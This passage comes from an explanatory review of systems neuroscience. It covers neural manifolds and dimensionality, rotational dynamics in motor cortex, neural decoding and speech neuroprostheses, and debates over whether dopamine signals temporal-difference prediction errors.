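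The extra neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity, meaning that its response to a combination is not the sum of its responses to the parts. Such neurons are common in the prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead important for planning and working memory. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed 237 prefrontal neurons from monkeys that had to remember two objects in order, and many of these neurons had nonlinear mixed selectivity. The task had 24 conditions, given by four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two kinds of memory test.

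They asked whether the population still carried information about a variable, such as the type of test, when no single neuron was selective for it in the usual sense. They kept all the neurons but added noise so that each one's average response was the same for both tests. Early in the trial, a decoder then performed at chance. Its accuracy rose well above chance as the monkeys saw more objects and the number of possible conditions grew. This is possible because a neuron might respond more to one object in the first test and more to another in the second. These differences average out for each neuron but remain in the pattern across neurons.

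They also counted how many ways of dividing the 24 conditions into two groups a linear readout could learn. With enough neurons, it could learn nearly all of them from activity in the two-object memory period. If each neuron had signalled only one feature of the task, it could have learned only a tiny fraction. To get enough neurons, the researchers combined neurons from separate recordings and simulated more by relabelling the objects, so they never recorded that many at once.

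When the monkeys made mistakes, the number of learnable groupings fell sharply, though a decoder could still identify both objects. The fall came from the nonlinear part of the responses. This fits the idea that the monkeys need nonlinear mixing to choose correctly, but it is a correlation. A lapse of attention, for example, could cause both the mistakes and the change in activity.

Mixing also makes it harder to generalize. If neurons signal *a* and *b* separately, a readout trained to decode *a* while *b* is 0 will still work when *b* is 1. But if a different set of neurons responds to each combination, the animal has to learn each one from scratch.

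### How many dimensions?

The joint activity of *N* neurons at one moment is a point in a space with *N* axes, one for each neuron's firing rate. As the activity changes, the point moves, and the surface to which it mostly keeps is the neural manifold. Researchers usually start with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in this space along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. If the variances along these directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, one measure of dimensionality is the participation ratio:

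*D* = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For variances of 4, 1 and 1, this is 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2. Three equal variances would give 3.

In motor cortex, about ten dimensions often capture most of the variance in the activity of a hundred neurons while a monkey reaches for targets. This may be because the task is simple, or because connections between the neurons rule out most patterns of activity. Perich and Narain, in *A neural manifold view of the brain*, think these low-dimensional spaces, called manifolds, reflect both constraints. Sadtler and colleagues (2014) provided some of the best evidence for the second. Their monkeys controlled a cursor through a decoder that translated motor cortex activity into movement, and the experimenters then changed the decoder. The monkeys usually adapted within a session if the new decoder required patterns on their existing manifold, but mostly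 failed if it required patterns outside it. Later work from the same group showed that monkeys could learn some of those patterns with days of practice.

Visual cortex looked different. Stringer and colleagues (2019) showed 2,800 natural images to mice while recording about 10,000 neurons in V1. They counted only the variance that repeated when they showed the same images again. The variance along the *n*th dimension was roughly proportional to 1/*n*, with no point at which the remaining dimensions became negligible. They argued that a much slower decline would make the code fragile, because a tiny change in an image could greatly change the response. In this view, V1 uses about as many dimensions as it can while still responding similarly to similar images.

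A single number describes such a spectrum badly. If variance follows 1/*n* over a thousand dimensions, the participation ratio is about 34, but it takes about 470 dimensions to capture 90 per cent of the variance. The spectrum's shape is also disputed. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* re-estimated it with new statistical methods and found that variance in the later dimensions falls faster than 1/*n*, so the early ones hold more of the signal.

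Manley and colleagues (2024) recorded up to a million neurons across the mouse's cortex and found that the number of reliable dimensions kept rising with the number of neurons recorded. Sixteen dimensions related to the animal's behaviour contained half of the variance. Most of the others had no obvious connection with anything the mouse saw or did.

Perich's essay *Dimensionality* (2026) argues that the low and high estimates probably don't conflict, because researchers use "dimensionality" for several different quantities. The ambient dimensionality is the number of recorded neurons. The embedding dimensionality is the number of straight axes needed to contain the activity, which is what PCA estimates. The intrinsic dimensionality is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the manifold. His example is an origami crane, a two-dimensional sheet folded into a three-dimensional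 shape. In the brain, the activity of grid cells lies on a two-dimensional, doughnut-shaped surface that takes up about six dimensions of the recorded activity.

The gap between the two can be large even in a simple code. Eight neurons that signal a single variable, one of eight directions, have a participation ratio of 2 if they have broad cosine tuning, like the neurons in the population vector, and 7 if each neuron responds to only one direction. If a population had a separate neuron for every combination of three variables with ten values each, PCA would find 999 dimensions.

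Perich expects both embedding and intrinsic dimensionality to turn out higher than early studies suggested, because those studies used a narrow range of tasks. He worries that arguing over whether activity is "high" or "low" dimensional could become a distraction. His concern seems right for the comparison between motor and visual cortex, since neural activity in monkeys that made a few dozen types of reach could hardly have varied as much as activity in mice that saw 2,800 images.

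### Rotations in motor cortex

Researchers also study how the point moves. In the older view of motor cortex, a neuron's firing at each moment depends on features of the movement, such as the hand's velocity. In the dynamical view, the activity at each moment largely determines what comes next:

d**r**/d*t* = *f*(**r**) + **u**

Here **r** is the list of firing rates, *f* is a rule determined by the circuit and **u** is input from elsewhere. A neuron might then appear tuned to velocity even if its function is not to represent velocity.

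Before a reach, motor cortex is active for hundreds of milliseconds while the arm stays still. In the dynamical view, this activity sets the starting point from which the movement unfolds. The activity could change without moving the arm if its effects on the muscles cancel. Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates. If one rate rises by ten spikes per second and the other falls by ten, the population's activity has changed but the muscle receives the same drive. Kaufman and colleagues (2014) found that preparatory activity in monkeys consisted mostly of changes that cancel in this way.

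Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, then looked for a simple rule in the movement that follows. They averaged each neuron's firing over many repeats of the same reach, for 27 to 108 types of reach, and reduced the population to its top six principal components. Within these they searched for the plane in which the activity came closest to a pure rotation, where the point (*x*, *y*) obeys

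d*x*/d*t* = −ω*y*, d*y*/d*t* = ω*x*

and ω sets the speed of turning. A pendulum's position and velocity, suitably scaled, follow the same rule.

In all four monkeys the activity rotated for about one cycle, in the same direction for every reach, even for reaches in opposite directions. The preparatory state set the starting angle and the size of the rotation. The best plane captured 28 per cent of the variance on average, and two or three such planes together captured 50 to 70 per cent. Neither the recorded muscle activity nor simulated neurons tuned to the hand's velocity rotated consistently. But the researchers reproduced a shoulder muscle's activity very closely by adding two rotations with fixed speeds. Faster reaches came with larger rotations rather than quicker ones, as this model predicts.

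Critics have asked whether the method would find rotations in almost any sequence of activity. If one group of neurons peaks shortly before another, plotting the first group's activity against the second's gives a loop. Lebedev and colleagues (2019) argued that the published rotations are mostly a sign of such sequences and don't explain how the cortex works. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) had already shown that simulated neurons tuned to velocity produce rotations if they respond with different delays. They then shuffled the types of reach separately for each neuron in a way that preserved the overall correlations between neurons. The rotations in the simulation stayed about as strong after the shuffle, but those in the monkey data and in a dynamical model became weaker.

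So the rotations are probably more than an accident of timing, but motor cortex may not produce them by itself. Churchland and colleagues left open whether the circuit that produces them is local or includes loops through the spinal cord and deeper brain structures. Sauerbrei and colleagues (2020) found that when mice reached for food, disturbing the input to motor cortex from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, disrupted both the cortical pattern and the movement. Rotations are weak or absent in motor cortex when monkeys grasp objects, so they may occur only during certain arm movements.

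### Small changes that alter the dynamics

Methods like Churchland's fit a linear rule, in which doubling the activity doubles its rate of change. The theorist Xiao-Jing Wang argues in *The missing half of the neurodynamical systems theory* (The Transmitter, October 2025) that the field has neglected what only nonlinear systems can do. He is mainly concerned with bifurcations, where a small change in a property of a circuit produces a new kind of behaviour.

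A group of neurons that excite one another can hold a memory if their connections are strong enough. In a simple model, each neuron fires at 50 spikes per second if its input exceeds 20 units and is silent otherwise. Its input is the group's firing rate multiplied by a connection strength *w*. Firing continues after a brief stimulus ends only if 50*w* is greater than 20, so *w* must exceed 0.4. Above that value, silence and steady firing are both attractors, states to which the group returns after a small disturbance.

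Xiao-Jing Wang thinks this could explain why the prefrontal cortex holds information in working memory and early sensory areas generally don't, even though they have similar circuits. In primates, excitatory neurons in the prefrontal cortex have more connections with one another, which may push that area past the threshold. He applies the same idea to a dispute over decision-making. Some researchers find that activity ramps up gradually as an animal gathers evidence, while others find that it jumps from low to high at a random time. The same circuit model can produce either pattern with modest changes to its parameters, so he thinks the findings don't necessarily conflict.

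That answer makes the model harder to test. If it can produce both ramps and jumps, neither observation counts against it unless someone has measured the relevant parameter separately. A better test would be to change the strength of the connections and see whether the activity switches between ramps and jumps at the predicted point.

### From geometry to algorithm

The Transmitter's *Neural population-based approaches have opened new windows into neural computations and behavior* acknowledges that critics often claim manifolds have added nothing to classic studies of single neurons. Manifolds can help distinguish the two devices that count clicks. A device that keeps separate left and right counts needs two numbers to specify its state, so its activity fills a two-dimensional region. A device that keeps a running difference needs only one number. If one pool of neurons represents a left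 lead and another represents a right lead, the activity follows a bent line. PCA would find two dimensions in both devices, but the intrinsic dimensionality is two for the first and one for the second.

As before, this works only if the total number of clicks varies, because if every train contains twelve, the two final counts also lie on a line. Variance is also an unreliable measure of importance, since a direction that accounts for 1 per cent of it may be the one that drives the muscles.

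Population activity can also have similar shapes in different circuits. Whittington and Dorrell point out that grid cells and place cells, two types of neuron that fire according to an animal's location, look much alike after PCA on recordings from a rat exploring a box. Yet their individual responses clearly differ, which led researchers to develop separate models of how each type works. Whittington and Dorrell concede that other population analyses, such as comparing activity across environments, would distinguish the two.

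Even a perfect measurement of the manifold would not reveal the rule by which inputs move the activity along it. A device that kept a running difference between click counts but ignored every click after the tenth would trace the same curve as one that counted them all.

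## Decoding brain activity, and what a successful decoder proves

Experimenters can often read a variable from a neural population's activity without knowing the rule by which that activity changes. To do this, they fit a decoder to recordings in which they already know the variable's value. The population vector is an early example of a decoder. Decoders now let a few paralysed people speak through a computer. They are also the usual way to find out what information a brain region carries, but the results of that use are much harder to interpret.

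### Building and testing a decoder

A linear decoder, like the linear readout described earlier, compares a weighted sum of firing rates with a threshold. Suppose neuron A averages 10 spikes per second before a monkey reaches left and 6 before it reaches right, while neuron B averages 4 and 8. A's rate minus B's then averages 6 before left reaches and −2 before right ones, so a decoder could output "left" whenever the difference exceeds 2. With hundreds of neurons, a computer adjusts the weights to reduce errors on a set of training trials.

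Accuracy on the training trials means little. With 100 neurons and 50 trials, some set of weights will almost always separate two groups of trials perfectly, even if the experimenter assigned the trials to groups by tossing a coin. Experimenters therefore test the decoder on held-out trials, which they did not use to fit it. They often divide the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the other, and repeat until each part has been tested.

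The same rule applies to every other choice that affects accuracy. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, tried to distinguish seven words using half a second of activity in motor cortex. The most informative half-second varied between people, so they chose it using only the training trials. Choosing whichever half-second worked best on the test trials would have inflated the measured accuracy.

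A decoder's score also needs to be compared with chance. Guessing among seven equally common words is right 14.3 per cent of the time, and Kunz and colleagues counted a result only if its whole 95 per cent confidence interval lay above that. Chance is higher when one answer is more common than the others. If an experimenter runs one condition in the morning and another in the afternoon, a decoder may also succeed just because firing rates drifted in between. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a decoder that receives each word's position in a text gains accuracy that doesn't come from brain activity, because the content changes gradually through the text.

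### Speech prostheses

In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023) decoded sentences from a large vocabulary as a woman tried to say them. She had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and could no longer speak intelligibly. Half of her 256 electrodes were in an area that controls the face and mouth, and only those proved useful. Every 80 milliseconds, an artificial neural network converted their signals into a probability for each of the phonemes, the sounds that make up words. A language model, which estimates how likely each sequence of words is in English, then helped find the most probable sentence.

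In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) placed all 256 electrodes in speech areas of a man with ALS, and their decoder made far fewer errors. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026), the same man used an improved system at home for more than 3,800 hours. The table gives results for sentences the experimenters supplied. The error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words intended.

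| Study | Participants | Electrodes implanted | Way of speaking | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 1 | 256 | aloud | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | 1 | 256 | aloud | 125,000 | 31.6 | 2.5% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | 256 | aloud | 125,000 | 30.6 | under 1% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | 256 | silent mouthing | 125,000 | 49.7 | 3.5% |
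| Kunz and colleagues, 2025 | 3 | 256 each | imagined | 50 | self-paced | 14–33% |
| Kunz and colleagues, 2025 | 2 | 256 each | imagined | 125,000 | self-paced | 26–54% |

The decoder was less accurate when the man chose his own words. At home, he produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. He rated 53 per cent as exactly right and another 26 per cent as mostly correct, and he corrected 13 per cent himself. Accuracy fell partly because he often ran several sentences together, which gave each combined sentence more chances to contain an error. Newer implants have more electrodes. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes the first user of an implant with more than 400 electrodes, but the results are preliminary and have not been peer reviewed.

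Kunz and colleagues found that imagined words produce much the same patterns in motor cortex as attempted ones, but weaker. A decoder trained only on attempted speech worked above chance on imagined speech, so a prosthesis might pick up words its user meant to keep private. But the intention to speak also shifted the average activity. In tests on recorded data, training a decoder to treat imagined speech as silence largely prevented it from decoding imagined words.

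Unprompted thought was much harder to decode. The decoded numbers tended to rise as two participants silently counted shapes, but the output was mostly gibberish when participants thought freely about something such as a favourite quotation.

### How much comes from the language model

Willett and colleagues measured the neural decoder and the language model separately. The decoder got 19.7 per cent of phonemes wrong before the language model was applied. If those errors were independent, the decoder would get every phoneme right in only about 42 per cent of four-phoneme words, yet the full system got 76 per cent of words right. A better language model, applied later to the same phoneme probabilities, cut the word error rate from 23.8 to 17.4 per cent. With a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder made slightly more phoneme errors, but the word error rate was only 9.1 per cent because there were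 so few words to choose from.

Other systems also depend on language models, to different degrees. In a 2021 prosthesis by Moses and colleagues, the language model lowered the median word error rate by 35 percentage points, according to *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* reports that 61.5 per cent of Mandarin characters were decoded correctly from neural activity alone, and 73.1 per cent with a simple language model. In *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026) decoded recordings from the man in Card's studies without a language model and got 23.8 per cent of characters wrong.

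Wairagkar and colleagues (2025) turned the same man's brain activity directly into a synthetic voice, also without a language model. Listeners who transcribed it got about 44 per cent of the words wrong. The system had to produce each sound almost at once, without waiting for later activity, so this error rate doesn't isolate what the language model adds.

Comparing published error rates is therefore a poor way to judge how well a system reads the brain. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) notes that much of the improvement on a shared set of recordings came from language modelling rather than better use of the neural signal. Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, adds that scores overstate what users can communicate if they count only the words a system supports. Still, the language model has no access to what the person wants to say, and it narrows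 down an ambiguous signal as a listener does with speech in a noisy room.

### Language and images from fMRI

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, warn that picking an item from a list, transcribing exact words and reconstructing meaning need different tests, even though all three can produce text. fMRI is too slow for transcription because a person may hear more than twenty words during a single blood-oxygen response. Tang and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct meaning instead. They scanned three people listening to stories for 16 hours each, and fitted a model that predicted the brain's response to any sequence of words. To decode a new story, they used a language model to generate possible continuations and kept those whose predicted responses best matched the scan.

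The output often kept the gist. When a speaker mentioned not having a driving licence yet, the decoded text was about a woman who had not started learning to drive. But the word error rate was about 94 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent for text the language model generated without brain data. Measures of meaning showed a clearer benefit from the scans, which mostly steered the topic while the language model supplied the fluency.

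This problem is worst when the neural signal is weak. In *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG*, Maghsoudi and Kankanala (2026) used magnetic recordings from outside the head and found that a language model improved decoding more for imagined speech than for heard speech.

Image decoders also combine brain data with a generative model. Scotti and colleagues (2024) used scans of four people, each of whom viewed thousands of photographs over 40 sessions. About 99 per cent of the time, their decoder, MindEye2, correctly picked the photograph a person was viewing from a set of 300, which is strong evidence that the scans contain detailed information. To draw a picture, MindEye2 passed its estimates to an image generator trained on huge numbers of other pictures. Shirakawa and colleagues, in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, found that related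 methods did poorly on a different dataset. In the original dataset, the training and test images fell into overlapping clusters. They concluded that much of the realism came from matching a scan to a familiar category and filling in the rest with the generator.

### A map of the mouse brain

The largest survey of what experimenters can decode from each brain region is the International Brain Laboratory's *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025). Twelve laboratories trained mice on the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a reward. The patch was sometimes faint or invisible. After the first 90 trials, it appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time for a block of trials, then switched to favour the other, so the mice could also use their experience to judge which side was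 more likely.

The laboratories made 699 probe insertions in 139 mice and recorded 621,733 units in 279 regions. About 75,000 of the units passed strict checks that each was a single, well-isolated neuron. Linear decoders could identify the side of the patch mainly from visual areas and a limited set of other regions. They could identify the mouse's choice from many more regions, especially in the midbrain and hindbrain. Activity almost everywhere in the brain was enough to decode whether the mouse had received a reward. A companion study by Findling and colleagues decoded the mouse's expectation about the side from 20 to 30 per cent of regions, including the thalamic relay between the eye and the cortex.

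The blocks made it hard to calculate how well a decoder would do by chance, because slow drift in firing could line up with them by accident. The researchers therefore generated artificial sequences of trials by the same rules and trained decoders to predict those from the real recordings. They counted a region only if decoders could predict the true sequence from its neurons better than the artificial ones.

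This control doesn't establish what the signals represent. Mice lick and move differently after a reward, so a decoder for reward may actually detect licking. Mice also usually choose correctly, so a decoder for which side the patch is on can partly rely on activity related to the choice. For single neurons, the researchers reduced this problem by comparing trials that differed in only one variable.

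### From decodable to represented to used

Even in a fair test, a successful decoder shows only that a region's activity carries information about a variable or about something correlated with it. Researchers often go further and treat the decoder as evidence that the region represents the variable, meaning that its activity stands for the variable in the brain's own processing. They may then assume that the brain uses that representation to guide behaviour.

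In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) criticised the inference that the brain represents whatever can be decoded from its activity, which they called the decoder's dictum. A decoder uses any pattern that improves its score, whether or not the brain can use it. For example, few people would say that the retina represents cats, but a powerful enough decoder could tell from the retina's activity whether a photograph shows a cat, because all the brain's visual information about the cat passes through the retina.

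Many researchers use only linear decoders, because a single neuron could compute a similar weighted sum. But a successful linear decoder shows only that a neuron with the right connections could read the variable, not that any neuron has those connections. The argument is weaker still for fMRI, because no neuron receives the blood signal as input. Decoding can also fail even when neurons carry the information. Dubois and colleagues (2015) could decode the identity of a face from single neurons in a monkey's face-selective cortex but not from fMRI patterns in the same area.

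It is also doubtful to infer that the brain uses the information a decoder finds, as a result from Kunz and colleagues shows. Their decoder identified words from activity in one woman's motor cortex. It was right 92.1 per cent of the time for words she was hearing, but only 80 per cent of the time for words she was trying to say aloud. It would be strange to conclude that her motor cortex matters more for hearing than for speaking.

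Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) looked in people's behaviour for evidence that the brain uses the information a decoder finds. They fitted linear decoders to fMRI patterns from small patches of the brain to distinguish pictures by category, such as animals from inanimate objects. A decoder's score indicates how far a pattern lies from the boundary between the categories. If the brain reads the patterns in a similar way, people should be quicker to categorise objects whose patterns lie farther from the boundary. With the boundary at zero, they should categorise a dog that scores 3 faster than a worm that scores 0.5.

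They could decode category throughout the visual parts of the brain, but the distances predicted behaviour in only some of these regions, most strongly towards the front of the visual cortex on the underside of the temporal lobe. Predicting behaviour is better evidence that the brain uses the information than decoding alone, but it is still a correlation, because a region might merely receive a copy of the signal that guides the response. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite the study in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, arguing that researchers should change the information and check whether later activity or behaviour changes as predicted. Experimenters have sometimes silenced a region whose activity tracks a decision and found that the decision did not change.

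A successful decoder shows that neurons receiving the decoded activity have at least a certain amount of information available to them. For example, when Stringer and colleagues decoded tiny differences in orientation from mouse V1, they ruled out a lack of information in V1 as the reason mice did worse than the decoder in behavioural tests. The total information in the activity also limits what downstream neurons can extract from it, because later processing cannot add information about the stimulus.

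Prostheses also use decoded brain activity to control a device. In a study by Card and colleagues, a participant moved a computer cursor using electrodes in his speech cortex, watching the screen and correcting his aim as he went. At first he imagined moving his hand, but he later reported just moving the cursor by "intuition". This shows that the decoder's readout is sufficient for control, but not that his brain normally reads those neurons in the same way.

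### Why a prosthesis does not need the algorithm

A speech prosthesis needs a reliable relationship between a person's brain activity and the words they are trying to say, and enough examples to learn it from. By the time motor cortex is active, the brain has already chosen and ordered the words, so the decoder doesn't have to model how that happened. Card and colleagues' system also kept adjusting to drift in the signals, and the user could change how he spoke and correct mistakes. None of this required a theory of how the brain produces speech. Similarly, a prosthesis connected to either of the click-counting devices could report which side was ahead without anyone knowing whether the device stored one number or two.

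The decoding network may itself need explaining. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026) studied a network trained on one person's recordings. They replaced its internal activity when decoding imagined speech with its activity when decoding speech spoken aloud. The output improved, and they traced the effect to a small part of the network. The experiment helps explain how the decoder works, but not how the person's brain produces speech.

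## Dopamine signals and the learning algorithm they are said to carry

In the 1980s, computer scientists developed an algorithm for learning from rewards. In the 1990s, neuroscientists noticed that one of its internal quantities closely matched the firing of certain dopamine cells in the midbrain. Whittington and Dorrell count this among the cases in which single neurons pointed to the brain's algorithm. Many laboratories have since found the same match, but specialists now disagree about whether that algorithm or a different one produces it.

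### Temporal-difference learning

In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin trained rats with one cue until they fully expected the outcome that followed, then presented a new cue together with the first. The rats learned little about the new cue, even though the outcome always followed it. This effect, called blocking, suggests that animals learn from an outcome only when it surprises them. As Dudhabhate and Costa recount in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026), the Rescorla-Wagner model explained blocking by making learning depend on the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto then extended the idea to events that unfold over time, in an algorithm called temporal-difference (TD) learning.

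The algorithm divides experience into states, such as "the light has just come on", and gives each one a value *V*, which estimates the rewards still to come. Each time the learner moves from one state to the next, it calculates a reward prediction error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next state) − *V*(current state)

Here *r* is the reward received and γ is a discount factor, usually slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward two steps away is worth 0.81 times as much as an immediate one. The learner then multiplies the error by a learning rate, α, and adds the result to the value of the current state.

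Suppose a light comes on and a drop of juice worth 1 follows. For simplicity, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. The light comes rarely and unpredictably, so the time before it keeps a value of zero.

| Stage | Value of the light | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Second trial | 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
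| After learning | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, no juice | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

Learning moves the error from the juice to the light. If several states lie between the two, value spreads back through them one at a time, so the error should move gradually backwards. The algorithm also explains blocking. Once the light fully predicts the juice, no error remains to drive learning about a tone presented with the light.

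### Recordings and stimulation

Wolfram Schultz's group had been recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys for more than a decade when Schultz, Dayan and Montague published *A neural substrate of prediction and reward* (1997). The neurons fired a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a cue predicted juice, the neurons fired at the cue and no longer responded to the juice. If no juice came, their firing dropped at about the time the juice was due. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55 to 80 per cent of the recorded dopamine neurons behaved this way.

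The drop in dopamine firing when an expected reward does not arrive is the most persuasive part of the evidence, because nothing happens in the outside world at that moment. But the drop is a poor measure of how large a negative error is, because dopamine neurons usually fire only about five spikes per second, and their rate can rise much further than it can fall.

Steinberg and colleagues (2013) used blocking to test whether these bursts cause learning. They genetically altered dopamine neurons in rats so that light would make them fire (optogenetics). The rats learned that one cue predicted sugar water, then received sugar water after that cue and a new one together. Normally they would learn little about the new cue, because they already expected the sugar water. But when the experimenters activated the dopamine neurons as the sugar water arrived, the rats later went to the reward port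 more often when the new cue came on alone, as if the sugar water had surprised them. Rats that received the same stimulation between trials did not.

This is strong evidence that dopamine can drive learning, but it doesn't establish what the animal learns. In TD learning, a burst adds value to whatever came before it. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned about cues. The rats associated the cues with the particular events that followed, including events that had no value themselves, but the cues did not gain value. Dudhabhate and Costa regard findings like this as the strongest challenge to the theory, because an error about value alone cannot teach an animal that one neutral event follows another.

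### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

One extension keeps the prediction error but gives different neurons different predictions. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Dabney and colleagues suggested that some neurons learn more from positive errors and others more from negative ones. Suppose a reward is either 0 or 10 with equal probability. A prediction *V* settles where the two kinds of error balance:

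α₊(10 − *V*) = α₋*V*

α₊ and α₋ are the learning rates for positive and negative errors. If they are equal, *V* settles at the average, 5. If α₊ is three times as large as α₋, *V* settles at 7.5, and if α₋ is three times as large as α₊, it settles at 2.5. Together, neurons with different ratios of α₊ to α₋ represent the range of possible rewards as well as the average.

The crucial data came from mice that received one of seven amounts of water at random. Some neurons switched from slowing their firing to speeding it up at small amounts and others at large ones, whereas neurons sharing one prediction should all switch at the same amount. Each neuron's switching point was similar in separate halves of the data. Differences in excitability alone could explain the range of switching points, but neurons with higher switching points also tended to respond more steeply to positive errors than to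 negative errors, as the theory predicts.

Lowet and colleagues (2025) looked for the same information in the striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine. They found neurons that represented how variable a reward was, separately from its average. Destroying the dopamine input disrupted this representation but left the representation of average value intact.

### Ramps, movement and salience

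Howe and colleagues (2013) found that dopamine in the striatum of rats rose steadily as the rats approached a reward they fully expected. Standard TD learning predicts no error there, so some researchers concluded that dopamine signals value itself and motivates the animal to keep going.

Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether dopamine signals value or a temporal-difference (TD) error in mice moving towards a reward in virtual reality, by sometimes teleporting them closer to it. If dopamine signalled value, it should have jumped to the level for the new position and continued from there. Instead they saw a brief burst, as expected of a TD error, which reflects a change in value.

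A ramp can be a TD error if value climbs steeply enough. Values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at successive positions, with no discounting, give errors of 1, 2 and 4. But learning should gradually remove these errors, so supporters have to assume something that preserves them, such as a distorted sense of distance. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found ramps only when the gaps between trials were short compared with the trials themselves, which any theory of ramps now also has to explain.

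Other dopamine neurons don't fit the theory. Howe and Dombeck (2016) imaged dopamine fibres in the striatum of mice on a treadmill. The fibres that were active when the mice sped up were mostly not the ones that responded to unexpected rewards. Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009) gave monkeys cues that predicted either juice or an unpleasant puff of air to the face. The theory predicts a negative error after the air-puff cue, and some neurons did fire less. Others fired more after both cues, as if they signalled that something important was about to happen (salience).

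Supporters can reply that dopamine neurons have different functions in different places. Dudhabhate and Costa note that the prediction-error pattern is clearest in neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum. Experiments in that area therefore pose the most serious recent challenge.

### Learning backwards from rewards

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals look back from each reward to see what came before it. Bayes' rule can then convert this memory into a prediction:

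*P*(reward | cue) = *P*(cue | reward) × *P*(reward) / *P*(cue)

Suppose a cue appears 20 times an hour and an animal gets 10 rewards an hour, each preceded by the cue. Then *P*(cue | reward) is 1, and the chance that a reward follows the cue is 1 × 10/20, or one half. In the ANCCR model, the animal also corrects for how often the cue would precede a reward by chance. Dopamine, in this model, signals that an event matters enough for the animal to learn its causes.

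ANCCR reproduces many of the results that TD learning is known for explaining, including blocking and its reversal. Both algorithms compare an event with a baseline. TD learning subtracts the value of the moment just before the event, and ANCCR subtracts an average rate. In simple tasks, both predict a large dopamine response to a surprising reward. Both also predict that as an animal learns that a cue precedes the reward, the response to the cue grows and the response to the reward shrinks, so a recording that shows this pattern supports both algorithms.

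Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which TD learning and ANCCR made different predictions, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice. In one test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. TD learning predicts that the dopamine response to the sugar should start high and fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. The response rose in every mouse, as ANCCR predicts. The mice had licked eagerly from the start, so they had not slowly learned to like the sugar.

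In another test, one cue led to a second cue and then to a reward, and the experimenters suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. Their simulated TD model predicted that the mice would not learn, but all of them did. The dopamine response also did not move gradually backwards from the reward to the cue. Amo and colleagues had reported such a shift earlier that year, and the two groups have not resolved the difference.

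### Experiments since 2025

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) defended TD learning with an experiment on extra rewards. They trained mice with an odour that was followed by water 75 per cent of the time. One group then also received water without warning in previously blank trials. Another received the same extra water after a different odour. The unannounced water reduced both licking and the dopamine response to the original odour. When the second odour came before the extra water, licking did not fall and the dopamine response fell less.

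ANCCR predicted similar drops in both groups, because the original odour preceded the same share of rewards in each. None of the 21,000 combinations of settings the researchers tried matched the data. TD learning could explain the difference if waiting between trials had a value of its own. If the odour is worth 0.75 and waiting is worth nothing, the error at the odour is 0.75. If unannounced water raises the value of waiting to 0.3, the error falls to 0.45. Water that always follows an odour raises the value of waiting less, because the water is never immediate.

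But this works only with the right states. A TD model with no states between trials predicted no change in either group, and one with perfect timing predicted a similar drop in both. The best version assumed that a waiting mouse is unsure whether the next trial is near, and grows more confident that it is as time passes. Jeong and colleagues had already objected that TD learning is impossible to refute if modellers are free to choose the states. Qian and colleagues partly answered this by training an artificial network on the same odours and rewards, using only TD errors. The network developed similar states without anyone specifying them.

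In January 2026, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replied that the mice may have treated the two odours as alike. In the group with the extra odour, every reward still followed an odour, which could protect the original association. This is plausible, and the artificial network also represented the two odours in nearly the same way.

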